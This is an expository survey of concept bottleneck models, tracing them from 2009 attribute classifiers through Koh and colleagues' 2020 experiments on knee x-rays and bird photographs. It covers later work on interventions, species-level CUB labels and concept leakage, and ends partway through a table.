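# Concept Bottleneck Models: How They Are Built, from Hand-Annotated Concepts to CLIP-Based and LLM-Generated Concept Sets

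## What a concept bottleneck is, and the attribute classifiers that came before it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first scores an input on a list of properties with ordinary names, such as "has a red head" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spur present" for a knee x-ray, and then computes the answer from those scores alone. Most image classifiers skip the first step. They are neural networks that turn pixels into a label through thousands of intermediate numbers that have no names, so a radiologist who disagrees with the label can't tell which of those numbers is wrong. With a CBM, she can look up the score for bone spurs and overwrite it.

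*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present name. The literature has grown quickly since then. Of the papers surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### The two parts and the assumption between them

A concept, in this literature, is a property with a human-readable name that an input can have to some degree. Suppose somebody has drawn up a list of k concepts. The concept predictor g takes an input x and returns k scores, one per concept. The label predictor f takes those k scores and returns the label. The whole model is then

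ŷ = f(g(x)), with ĉ = g(x),

where the hats mark predictions, as against the true label y and the true concepts c. Usually g is a deep network and f is something a person can read, often a plain weighted sum. So a CBM has two accuracies: task accuracy (how often the label is right) and concept accuracy (how often the concept scores are right). A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

The design assumes that once the concepts c are known, the input x gives no further information about the label y. Formally, y ⊥ x | c, or equivalently P(y | x, c) = P(y | c). This is rarely quite true when the list of concepts is short and the task is hard. Knab and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. The missing information may be lost at the bottleneck, which lowers accuracy, or training may encode it in the concept scores in a form that the concept names do not describe. The second outcome,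 called leakage, is worse for someone reading the scores because nothing looks wrong.

### An invented example

The following model and its numbers are made up. The model uses three concepts to tell apart two red songbirds, the northern cardinal and the scarlet tanager. For each species, the label predictor multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the species with the higher total.

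| | Red body | Crest on head | Black wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for cardinal | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Weight for tanager | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Predicted score for one photograph | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The photograph shows a cardinal in poor light. Its crest is plainly there, but g has scored it at only 0.2. The totals are

- cardinal: 0.9 + 3(0.2) − 2(0.4) = 0.7
- tanager: 0.9 − 2(0.2) + 3(0.4) = 1.7

and the model answers "tanager". A birdwatcher now sets the crest score to 1 and leaves the rest alone. The cardinal's total rises to 3.1, the tanager's falls to 0.1, and the answer becomes "cardinal". Nobody retrained anything. Replacing a predicted concept score and recomputing the label in this way is an intervention.

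Knab and colleagues list three advantages of the design, and the cardinal example shows all of them. The birdwatcher can see why the model gave its answer (low crest, darkish wings), correct it, and locate the fault, which here is in g. If the model had still answered "tanager" with all three scores set to their true values, the fault would have been in the weights.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, and its effect on the prediction is not evidence of what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the predicted grade. They also warn that interventions become meaningless when concept accuracy is low, because the number labeled "crest" may then be tracking something else.

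The same example also shows the drawbacks of a CBM. Somebody has to label the training photographs for crests and wings, and a list of 112 attributes over some 12,000 photographs requires about 1.3 million yes-or-no labels. The example's list of concepts is also incomplete. A cardinal's thick orange beak would be enough to identify it, but no concept on the list mentions beaks, so f cannot use it. Missing concepts like this can make a CBM less accurate than a black-box baseline, which is the same kind of model without a concept layer. Adding more concepts or using a more complicated f can recover the accuracy, but the explanation of each prediction then becomes longer or harder to follow.

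### Tools and datasets that recur

Many later CBMs start from a backbone, a network that somebody has already trained on a large collection of images. The builder discards its final layer and keeps the vector of features just before it, which has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a common choice. The simplest thing to do with such features is to freeze the network and train a linear classifier on top, a linear probe. Trained on labels, the probe gives a reference accuracy for the backbone without concepts. Trained on a concept, it tests whether the features carry that concept at all. (Concept activation vectors, the basis of the 2022 method for adding a concept layer to a finished network, are directions in feature space found in much the same way.)

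A linear layer with thousands of non-zero weights per class is hardly more readable than the network beneath it. The usual remedy is the elastic net, a penalty on the weights β of a linear model. In its regression form the training procedure minimises

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α) ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ],

where X holds the features of N examples and β₀ is a constant. The last term, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many of them to exactly zero. The squared term steadies the solution when features are correlated. A larger λ gives a sparser layer, and solvers typically run through a whole series of values so that the user can choose a point between sparsity and accuracy.

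Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, applied this to ordinary networks without named concepts. On ImageNet, their sparse layer reached 72.24% accuracy, against 74.03% for the dense one, using about 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. They then showed annotators pictures of five features the model used for a class and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Annotators guessed right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where chance is 33%. Sparsity also exposed a fault in a toxic-comment classifier whose training was meant to remove a bias about identity groups. Adding the word "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just under the threshold. The annotators still had to work out from pictures what each feature responded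 to, whereas a CBM is supposed to name it.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made names cheap. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map into one vector space, and its training on captioned images pulls matching pairs together. The score of a concept k for an image I is a dot product, which Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, write as

score = ⟨CLIP_img(I), CLIP_text(k)⟩.

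CLIP can score images for a typed concept such as "a striped tail" without anyone labelling images for it, but the score may not measure that concept. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the score for "tail" goes up on photographs that show only a cat's face, because CLIP's scores for hair, muzzle and tail are correlated.

A handful of datasets turn up again and again. Koh and colleagues used the two with human concept labels.

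| Dataset | Content | Label to predict | Concept labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 bird photographs | 200 species | 112 yes-or-no attributes, in the selection of Koh and colleagues |
| Knee x-rays (Osteoarthritis Initiative) | 36,369 data points | Severity of arthritis, four grades | 10 graded findings by radiologists |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 60,000 images each, 32 by 32 pixels | 10 or 100 everyday classes | None |
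| ImageNet | About 1.3 million training photographs | 1,000 classes | None |

### The attribute classifiers of 2009

The two-step design existed more than a decade before the name "concept bottleneck". In 2009, several computer vision groups built systems around concepts, which they called attributes.

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) wanted to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "mustache", "rosy cheeks" and "eyeglasses", ran all of them on both faces, and used a final classifier to compare the two lists of scores. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the labels. The team kept a label only where three workers agreed, and gathered over 125,000 such labels in a month for less than $5,000. Accuracy varied widely between traits,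 with 95% for "smiling" and 64% for "wavy hair".

On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark of news photographs, the attribute scores gave 83.62% accuracy, which beat every earlier method. Kumar and colleagues noted that many cues to identity "cannot be described – at least not concisely", so they added "simile" classifiers, which score how much someone's mouth or nose resembles that of a reference person. Combining both kinds of score gave 85.29%, an early example of extending the vocabulary beyond plain words to recover accuracy. The bottleneck was not fully strict, because the final classifier also received six numbers on head pose and image quality.

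Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, had a different use in mind: recognising animals for which the system had no training images. People can say that a zebra has stripes and no paws without showing anyone a zebra. For their descriptions the three took an existing table from psychology of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 animals, and they collected 30,475 photographs to match, as ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) records. Their main method, direct attribute prediction, trains one classifier per attribute on the familiar animals. For a new photograph x it then picks the unseen animal z whose row in the table fits best, by maximising

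∏ₘ p(aₘᶻ | x) / p(aₘᶻ),

where aₘᶻ is the table's entry for attribute m and animal z, and the denominator corrects for how common that entry is. Gao (2016), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, lecture slides under the paper's own title, gives the accuracy as 40.5%, where chance is 10% and an ordinary classifier with training images of the same animals gets 65.9%. That gap is no clean measure of what attributes cost, because the ordinary classifier had seen the animals.

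The table assigns attributes to each species, so every picture of a species gets the same attributes, whether or not they are visible. Some attributes concern habits or geography. A classifier for where an animal lives has to rely on whatever in the picture correlates with that attribute.

Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, encountered two problems that CBM researchers still work on. The first was that their list of attributes was incomplete. They had people label 64 attributes on photographs of twenty kinds of object, but a simple classifier given these true labels identified the kind of object only 74% of the time. Cats and dogs, for example, could share every attribute on the list. They therefore added 1,000 unnamed attributes, each a learned split such as one separating cats from dogs. Named and unnamed attributes together gave 59.4% accuracy,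 compared with 58.5% for a classifier on the raw image features. The named attributes alone gave 54.6%, or 56.1% with better-chosen features.

The second problem was that a classifier may learn a correlated attribute instead of the intended one. If every wheel in the training pictures belongs to a car, bus, train or motorbike, a "wheel" classifier may learn "metallic" and then fail on a wooden carriage. In Farhadi and colleagues' training set, the true correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71. In a second set, with carriages and other new objects, it was 0.17, yet the two classifiers' outputs still correlated at 0.56. They reduced this to 0.28 by keeping only features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, and doing the same within every other class.

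### How end-to-end networks overtook them

All of these systems computed their attributes from hand-designed features, such as edge directions and colour histograms. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with a deep network that learned its own features from pixels. *Deep learning and face recognition* (2019) puts its gain over hand-engineered entries at 37%. In face recognition, the network DeepFace reached 97.35% on LFW in 2014, according to the survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018). This was just short of the 97.53% that Kumar and colleagues had measured for people looking at tightly cropped faces. *FaceNet* (2015) reported 99.63%. Neither network predicted named attributes as a step towards its decision.

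Attributes remained in use mainly where training images were scarce, and researchers working there acknowledged their weaknesses. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, observed that attributes are often harder to learn than the object categories themselves. For example, a classifier trained only on pictures of furry brown bears cannot tell "furry" from "brown". Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015), in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, criticized direct attribute prediction for training its attribute classifiers without regard to the final task and for wrongly treating attributes as independent. They kept the table of attributes but trained a single matrix W so that the score θ(x)ᵀWφ(y) ranks the right class first, where θ(x) is the image features and φ(y) is the class's row in the table. This method was more accurate than direct attribute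 prediction on animals and birds. But its objective doesn't require the coordinate for "striped" to be high on striped animals, so some of the accuracy may have come from letting coordinates drift from the attributes they are named after.

Koh and colleagues write that this history left "a perceived tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability", and "perceived" seems the right word, because none of these comparisons trained the same deep network with and without a layer of named concepts. The step from 85% to 99% on LFW changed several things at once. *VIPLFaceNet* (2016) describes the attribute classifiers as shallow models that rely mostly on hand-crafted local features, and *Learning Deep Face Representation* (2014) adds that their performance depends on the choice of attributes. The later networks also learned from far more data, up to hundreds of millions of images in FaceNet's experiments.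 Farhadi and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of the bottleneck itself. They lost 3.9 points by giving a classifier named attributes instead of raw features, or 2.4 with better-chosen features, but their result concerns hand-made features and a list of 64 attributes.

By 2018, a few groups had put human-readable intermediate steps back into deep networks for specific tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease and answering questions about images. The general comparison came in 2020.

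## 2020: training on concepts that people annotated

Koh and colleagues trained the same deep network with and without a layer of named concepts, on knee x-rays and on bird photographs. Their method works on almost any image classifier. It resizes one layer to k units, one per concept, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls each unit towards the value people gave that concept. The network up to and including that layer becomes the concept predictor g, and the rest becomes the label predictor f. Every training example needs concept values as well as a label, but the trained model takes only an image as input.

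### Independent, sequential and joint training

The two parts can be fitted in different orders, and the order matters most once somebody starts correcting concepts. Let L_Y measure the error on the label and L_C the error on a single concept, with i running over training examples and j over concepts. Independent training fits the two parts separately:

f̂ = argmin_f Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

ĝ = argmin_g Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

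Here f learns from the true concepts, although in use it will receive g's predictions, mistakes included. Sequential training keeps the same ĝ but fits f to its output:

f̂ = argmin_f Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

This lets f adapt to the errors g makes. If g often confuses grey wings with brown ones, f can learn to put less weight on both. Joint training fits everything at once:

f̂, ĝ = argmin_{f,g} Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

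In joint training, the label loss also updates the concept predictor g, so a concept score can drift from what the annotators meant if the drift helps to predict the label. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes the black-box baseline, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential model.

A later experiment shows how much the adapting can help. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the bird set-up after randomly flipping a share of the concept labels. With 30% of them flipped, the independent model named the right species in 23.3% of photographs and the sequential model in 47.0%. Both had a concept accuracy of 89.1%, since they train g in the same way, so the gap comes from the different inputs used to train f. The joint model named the right species in 59.8% of photographs,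 but its concept accuracy was only 67.6%. With 40% flipped, it still got half the species right, although its concept accuracy was 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Much of what f was using must have been leakage, which researchers began to study in 2021.

### The knees and the birds

The 36,369 x-ray data points come from 4,172 patients, one for each knee at each visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard scale for the severity of osteoarthritis. Koh and colleagues started with 18 clinical findings and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. Radiologists had not assessed most of these findings in patients who never reached grade 2, so the dataset records the unassessed findings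 as zeros. These zeros can't distinguish grade 0 from grade 1, and Koh and colleagues merged the two, which left four grades.

Radiologists decide the grade from these same findings, so the list of concepts is nearly complete by definition. This makes the x-rays a favourable case for a bottleneck.

Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took 28 questions from an online tool for identifying birds. The question about belly colour, for example, has 15 possible answers. Together the questions give 312 yes-or-no attributes, which Mechanical Turk workers filled in for every photograph. Their best system at the time named the right species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs.

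Each attribute label came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, and workers might disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by majority vote within each species. If more than half the photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. The bird concepts therefore describe a species, much as in the table that Lampert and colleagues used in 2009, whereas the x-ray concepts describe a single image.

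For the x-rays, g was a ResNet-18 and f was a small three-layer network. For the birds, g was an Inception-v3, a larger image network, and f was a single linear layer. Both backbones had been pretrained on ImageNet. Caltech warns on the bird dataset's download page that some of its photographs are also in ImageNet, so the bird accuracies may be too high. The overlap matters less for comparing models, because they all started from the same backbone.

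For joint training, Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The two values are not comparable because the bird model sums 112 concept losses and the x-ray model sums ten, and the losses are of different kinds.

### Accuracy with and without the concept layer

In the table, RMSE is the root mean square error. For the x-ray label, it is measured in grades on a scale from 0 to 3. Lower is better for all figures. The black-box baseline does not output concept scores, so its concept figures come from linear probes.

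| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Black-box baseline | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |
| Multitask, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On the x-rays, adding the concept layer did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint models were slightly better than the baseline. On the bird photographs, the joint model made 2.4 more mistakes per hundred than the baseline, and the other two concept models made between six and seven more.

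The multitask model in the last row learns the concepts as a side task. Its label prediction doesn't pass through them, so nobody can change the label by editing a concept. Like a CBM, it trains on the concept labels, which the baseline doesn't use. On the x-rays, it achieves about two thirds of the joint model's improvement over the baseline, so most of that improvement probably comes from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. On the birds, the joint model is 2.4 points less accurate than the baseline and 3.7 points less accurate than the multitask model. The second gap is the fairer measure of the bottleneck's effect on accuracy.

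The concept columns help show whether a concept layer is needed at all, since an ordinary network might learn about bone spurs and wing colours anyway, and a probe could then read them out. Koh and colleagues found that probes on the baseline predicted the concepts clearly less accurately than the concept layer did. On the birds, the probes' concept error was 0.09, against 0.03 for the concept layer. About 80% of the bird concept labels are "no", so always answering "no" would give an error of about 0.2. The probes had therefore recovered a good deal of the concept information, but far from all of it. On the x-rays, where the concepts are scaled so that guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 1, the probes reached 0.68 and the concept layers about 0.53. Even if a probe accurately found a direction in the features that predicts bone spurs, it would be unclear how to change the features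 so that only the network's estimate of bone spurs changes.

The concept labels also reduced the number of x-rays needed for training. With about 25% of the x-rays, the sequential model matched the baseline trained on all of them. But it used more labels, about 59,000 compared with the baseline's 21,340, because each x-ray needed ten findings as well as a grade. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be a good trade in medicine, since getting a new x-ray may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at an x-ray can note a few findings with little extra effort. On the bird dataset, the concept labels did not reduce the amount of data needed, and the baseline and the joint model outperformed the other two models at every training set size.

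Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which concepts make learning more efficient. Suppose x has d coordinates, each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ_C², and y is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². Define a model's excess error as the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With unlimited training data, the two excess errors shrink at rates whose ratio satisfies

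(excess error of independent CBM) / (excess error of baseline) ≤ [ (k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C² ] / [ σ_Y² + σ_C² ].

If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the label, the bound is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. It is this low because the model has to fit only k weights to the noisy labels instead of d. The bound rises towards 1 as the concepts get noisier. The calculation also assumes that the list of concepts is complete, which fits the knee data fairly well but the bird data less well.

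### Correcting the concepts

The previous section's cardinal showed an intervention on one photograph. To measure interventions over a whole test set, Koh and colleagues replaced the human expert with an oracle, a program that looks up the true value of a concept in the dataset. For an x-ray the procedure is:

1. Run g on the x-ray to get ten predicted concept values.
2. Take the first concept in a fixed order and replace its predicted value with the oracle's.
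3. Run f again on the edited list and record the new grade.
4. Correct the next concept as well, and continue down the order.

Koh and colleagues chose the order using the validation set, a part of the data held back from training. They corrected each concept on its own and ranked the concepts by how much each correction improved the predicted grade.

Correcting two concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a large effect compared with the 0.02 change from adding the concept layer. Koh and colleagues therefore suggested that a radiologist and a CBM together might do better than either alone, but they did not test this with radiologists. Studies with real users came later.

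The bird task needs an extra step because its label is a category and its concepts are yes-or-no. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives each concept's logit ℓ, an unbounded number that σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts to the probability that the concept is present. A certain "yes" would require an infinite logit, so there is no finite true value to copy in. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits on the training photographs if the oracle's answer was "yes", and to the 5th percentile if it was "no".

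They call this ad hoc. A rare concept that belongs to only ten of the 200 species is present in about 5% of photographs, so its 95th percentile lies near the border between birds that have it and birds that don't. Correcting the concept to "yes" may therefore give it only a weak value. As a check, they trained a joint model whose f receives probabilities, so that a correction sets the value to 0 or 1. Interventions worked better on this model, but its error before any correction rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

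They also corrected bird concepts in groups. One query about wing colour gives the values of "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing colours together, as it would if a person were asked. They queried the groups in random order, so many queries didn't help with a given bird, and a large gain took several queries. Later work chooses more carefully which concepts to query.

On both tasks, the independent model gained the most from correction. On the x-rays, it was slightly worse than the other two with no corrections and the best with all ten. The reason is the data f was trained on. Suppose g gives crested birds a crest score of about 0.4 and all others about 0.1. An f trained on these scores learns to treat 0.4 as a definite crest. If someone then corrects the score to 1, that value is far outside the range f was trained on, and its output may overshoot. The independent model's f is trained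 on the true concepts, so its training inputs are the same ones and zeros that corrections supply. It does worse before correction because its training data didn't include scores like 0.4.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed on the bird dataset that independently trained models generally benefit most from having their concepts corrected. But on photographs of skin disease with 22 concepts, correcting the concepts of sequential and joint models raised their average error, whichever concepts the researchers chose.

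Koh and colleagues had produced a failure of this kind on purpose. They trained a joint x-ray model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, so that the label counted for much more than the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its grade predictions slightly less accurate, because its concept scores had moved too far from the findings they were named after and f depended on those altered scores.

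When they replaced the three-layer f of the x-ray models with a single linear layer, task and concept accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but interventions helped less, and they could not explain why. So two CBMs can have similar accuracy on labels and concepts and still respond differently to a doctor's corrections. Anyone who wants a model for its interventions has to measure directly how much they help.

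### Birds on the wrong background

An ordinary classifier may learn to recognise a bird by its surroundings. To test whether a concept layer protects against this, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene, using one randomly chosen kind of scene for each species. In training, all black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths. For the test, they reassigned the scenes among the species, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops.

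| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 0.627 | – |
| Joint | 0.482 | 0.069 |
| Sequential | 0.496 | 0.072 |
| Independent | 0.482 | 0.072 |

The CBMs made far fewer mistakes than the baseline, although the baseline made fewer on ordinary bird photographs. Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, and each of these species appears on a different background, so the background predicts the species perfectly but predicts black wings poorly.

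The protection is only partial, since the CBMs still got nearly half of the birds wrong. The species-level labels may be part of the reason. Every cuckoo in the training set has the same concept list, so a network that recognises the forest path can predict the whole list from the background alone. Koh and colleagues call the test a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to help against every kind of shift.

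Later papers have reused the dataset. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 58.4% accuracy for a design that also models how concepts relate to one another and to the label, compared with 51.8% for the joint CBM of 2020. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) compares the plain CBM with newer models that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The newer models do very well when the backgrounds match those in training, but the plain CBM holds up better on shifted backgrounds, probably because a single number per concept leaves less room for information about the background.

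### One description per species

The majority vote affects nearly every result on the bird dataset, especially the intervention results. It gives each species its own list of 112 concept values, which every photograph of that species shares. Correcting all 112 concepts is therefore equivalent to telling the model the species. Park and colleagues reached 99.8% accuracy this way, and Shin and colleagues reduced the error to zero. A birdwatcher looking at one photograph could not supply these corrections, because some of the values describe parts hidden in the photograph or features that this particular bird lacks.

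*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the voted labels with the original labels for each image to measure how far the species lists depart from the photographs. The two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on only 84% when the comparison is limited to labels that the workers were sure of. A predictor that reported exactly what the workers saw in each photograph would therefore score about 82% by the usual measure, but the CBMs of 2020 scored about 97%. Some of the disagreement is surely the workers' error, but to score that far above 82%, a model has to predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible in the photograph. In principle, a model could reach 100% by recognising the species first and then looking up that species' list.

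Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns. Most in the dataset have black underparts and a few have white ones, but the majority vote labels them all black. The model is then more likely to name the species of a white-bellied tern correctly if it gets the belly color wrong, and a birdwatcher who truthfully changes "black" to "white" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Shin and colleagues worry about the same effect in data about people, where the minority might be, say, physicians of a particular race.

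Using the original per-image labels instead causes other problems. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM both ways, and its species accuracy was 72.6% with the voted labels and 58.2% with the per-image ones. They also trained classifiers on the true per-image concepts alone, without photographs, and the best reached only 37.5%. This probably explains why Shin and colleagues found that, without the vote, correcting concepts on the birds tends to increase the species error. If the predicted scores carry more information about the species than the true labels do, replacing them with the true labels loses information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the opposite for a smaller problem, with 25 species and all 312 attributes. Correcting every concept with its per-image value raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human labels, though correcting only a few changed little. Having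 fewer species and more attributes would both make the species easier to identify from the per-image labels.

When a photograph didn't show part of the bird, Koh and colleagues set the corrected values of that part's concepts to 0, because they wanted to avoid correcting a concept that no human could see. But 0 means "absent", so a tern whose black wings are out of view is recorded as having no black wings. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which g had already predicted every concept correctly, so an intervention should have changed nothing. The species error rose to more than seven times its starting value. Shin and colleagues advise against intervening on concepts for parts that are out of view.

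Unlike the oracle, people also make mistakes when they correct concepts. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered some wrong corrections, models trained on clean labels tolerated a few with little loss, but models trained on noisy labels got noticeably worse after even slight errors.

Most of these objections don't apply to the x-ray experiment, because its concept labels describe individual knees. Its result for two corrected concepts is better evidence that interventions work, although these corrections too came from the dataset's own labels rather than from a doctor using the model.

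### The cost of the labels

Workers had to label all 312 bird attributes before the labels could be combined by vote and filtered. That took about 3.7 million labels, compared with 1.3 million for the final 112 attributes. From timings recorded with the dataset, Shin and colleagues estimated an average of roughly 0.7 seconds per concept, which comes to more than 700 hours of labelling for fewer than 12,000 photographs. A new task with different concepts needs new labels, and if the concepts are clinical findings, radiologists have to do the labelling.

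Labeling concepts less carefully to save money can greatly reduce accuracy. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, flipping 10% of the bird concept labels lowered the independent model's species accuracy by 16.6 points, from 74.3% to 57.7%. Flipping species labels did much less damage, because a wrong species label affects the answer for only one photograph, whereas errors in the concept labels affect scores that all 200 species share.

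## 2021 onwards: label information hidden in concept scores

Most concepts are either present or absent, but a concept predictor gives each one a score such as 0.96, and the exact score can contain information unrelated to the concept. A label predictor trained on these scores learns to use this information when it improves its predictions, a problem known as leakage. Two 2021 papers measured the extent of leakage, and researchers have since disagreed about whether to remove it.

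### A cat and a dog with the same concepts

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept predictor returns these scores:

| | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
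| Every cat | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Every dog | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

All the scores are close to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor can compute

P(cat) = σ(100 × (fur − tail)),

which is 0.88 for the cats and 0.12 for the dogs, and so name every animal correctly.

Joint training favors this arrangement. The usual loss for such predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If every concept score were 0.98, the two concept losses would total 0.040 and the label loss would be 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. With the scores in the table, the concept losses total 0.061 and the label loss falls to 0.127. The arrangement therefore lowers the total loss for any concept weight λ below about 27. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 in their bird experiments.

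Someone who reads the output sees "fur, tail, therefore cat" and cannot tell why the answer wasn't "dog". Correcting the scores can also make the answer wrong. If she sees that a dog has fur and sets that score to 1, the difference becomes 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 and the answer changes to "cat". If she then sets the tail score to 1 too, the difference is zero and the model can only guess, because her two accurate corrections have removed the only information that separated the two animals.

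### The experiments of 2021

In this example the label loss pushes the scores apart, but leakage also occurs in sequential training, which fits the concept predictor before any label is used. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a sequential CBM to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The training and test data contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A label predictor given the true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time, but with the predicted probabilities it was right 69% of the time.

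This happens because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits lie closer to that boundary than others, so the probability roughly indicates an image's position in the data. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and a model given only that position could tell odd from even 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect as a projection in which the concept predictor maps the data onto a few directions and preserves some of its structure.

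Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They computed each input from three independent random numbers, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The concept list covered only the signs of the first two numbers. When those signs agree, they determine the label, and when they differ, the label depends on the sign of the third number, so the true concepts allow an accuracy of at most 75%. A joint CBM with these two concepts got above 90%, and each of its two scores partly revealed the sign of the third number. When they added an unnamed third unit to capture the missing information, it did not reliably align with the third number's sign, and the named scores still carried information about that sign.

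Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee x-rays and trained CBMs with a single concept each. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of that one finding, which gave an RMSE between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The one-concept joint models, trained with the same λ of 1 that Koh and colleagues had used, all had an RMSE between 0.44 and 0.50. For one finding, the RMSE was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the joint model, about as good as the black-box baseline of 2020, so the unit named after that finding was in effect predicting the grade. The sequential models' RMSEs were much closer to those from the true values, though slightly lower for nine of the ten findings, which fits the result on the digits.

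Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for bird concepts, marking the pixels that most affect a given score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the legs. Independent models, which learn concepts without the label loss, behaved the same way as joint ones, so that loss can't be the whole cause. The majority vote within each species is a more likely cause, since it gives every bird of a species the same leg color, which a model can then predict as well from the bird's head as from its legs. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept layers, and the maps are weaker evidence than the x-ray errors.

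### Hard concepts

Rounding the scores to zero or one would remove the hidden label information in the cats and dogs example. In a hard CBM, the label predictor accepts only zeros and ones. To keep the concept predictor's uncertainty, Havasi and colleagues draw 200 random lists of zeros and ones according to the predicted probabilities, run the label predictor on each and average the outputs.

This creates a new difficulty. If a model is unsure whether an animal has fur or scales and draws the two concepts separately, some of its lists will contain both. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, each with knowledge of those already drawn:

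p(c | x) = ∏ₖ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

Once "fur" has been sampled as "yes", the probability of "scales" can drop to almost zero. When a person corrects a concept, the method reweights the sampled concept lists by how well each fits the correction, so correcting a concept late in the order also changes the estimates for earlier ones.

The results on the bird photographs use a strict measure of concept accuracy, the share of photographs with all 112 concepts right at once.

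| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
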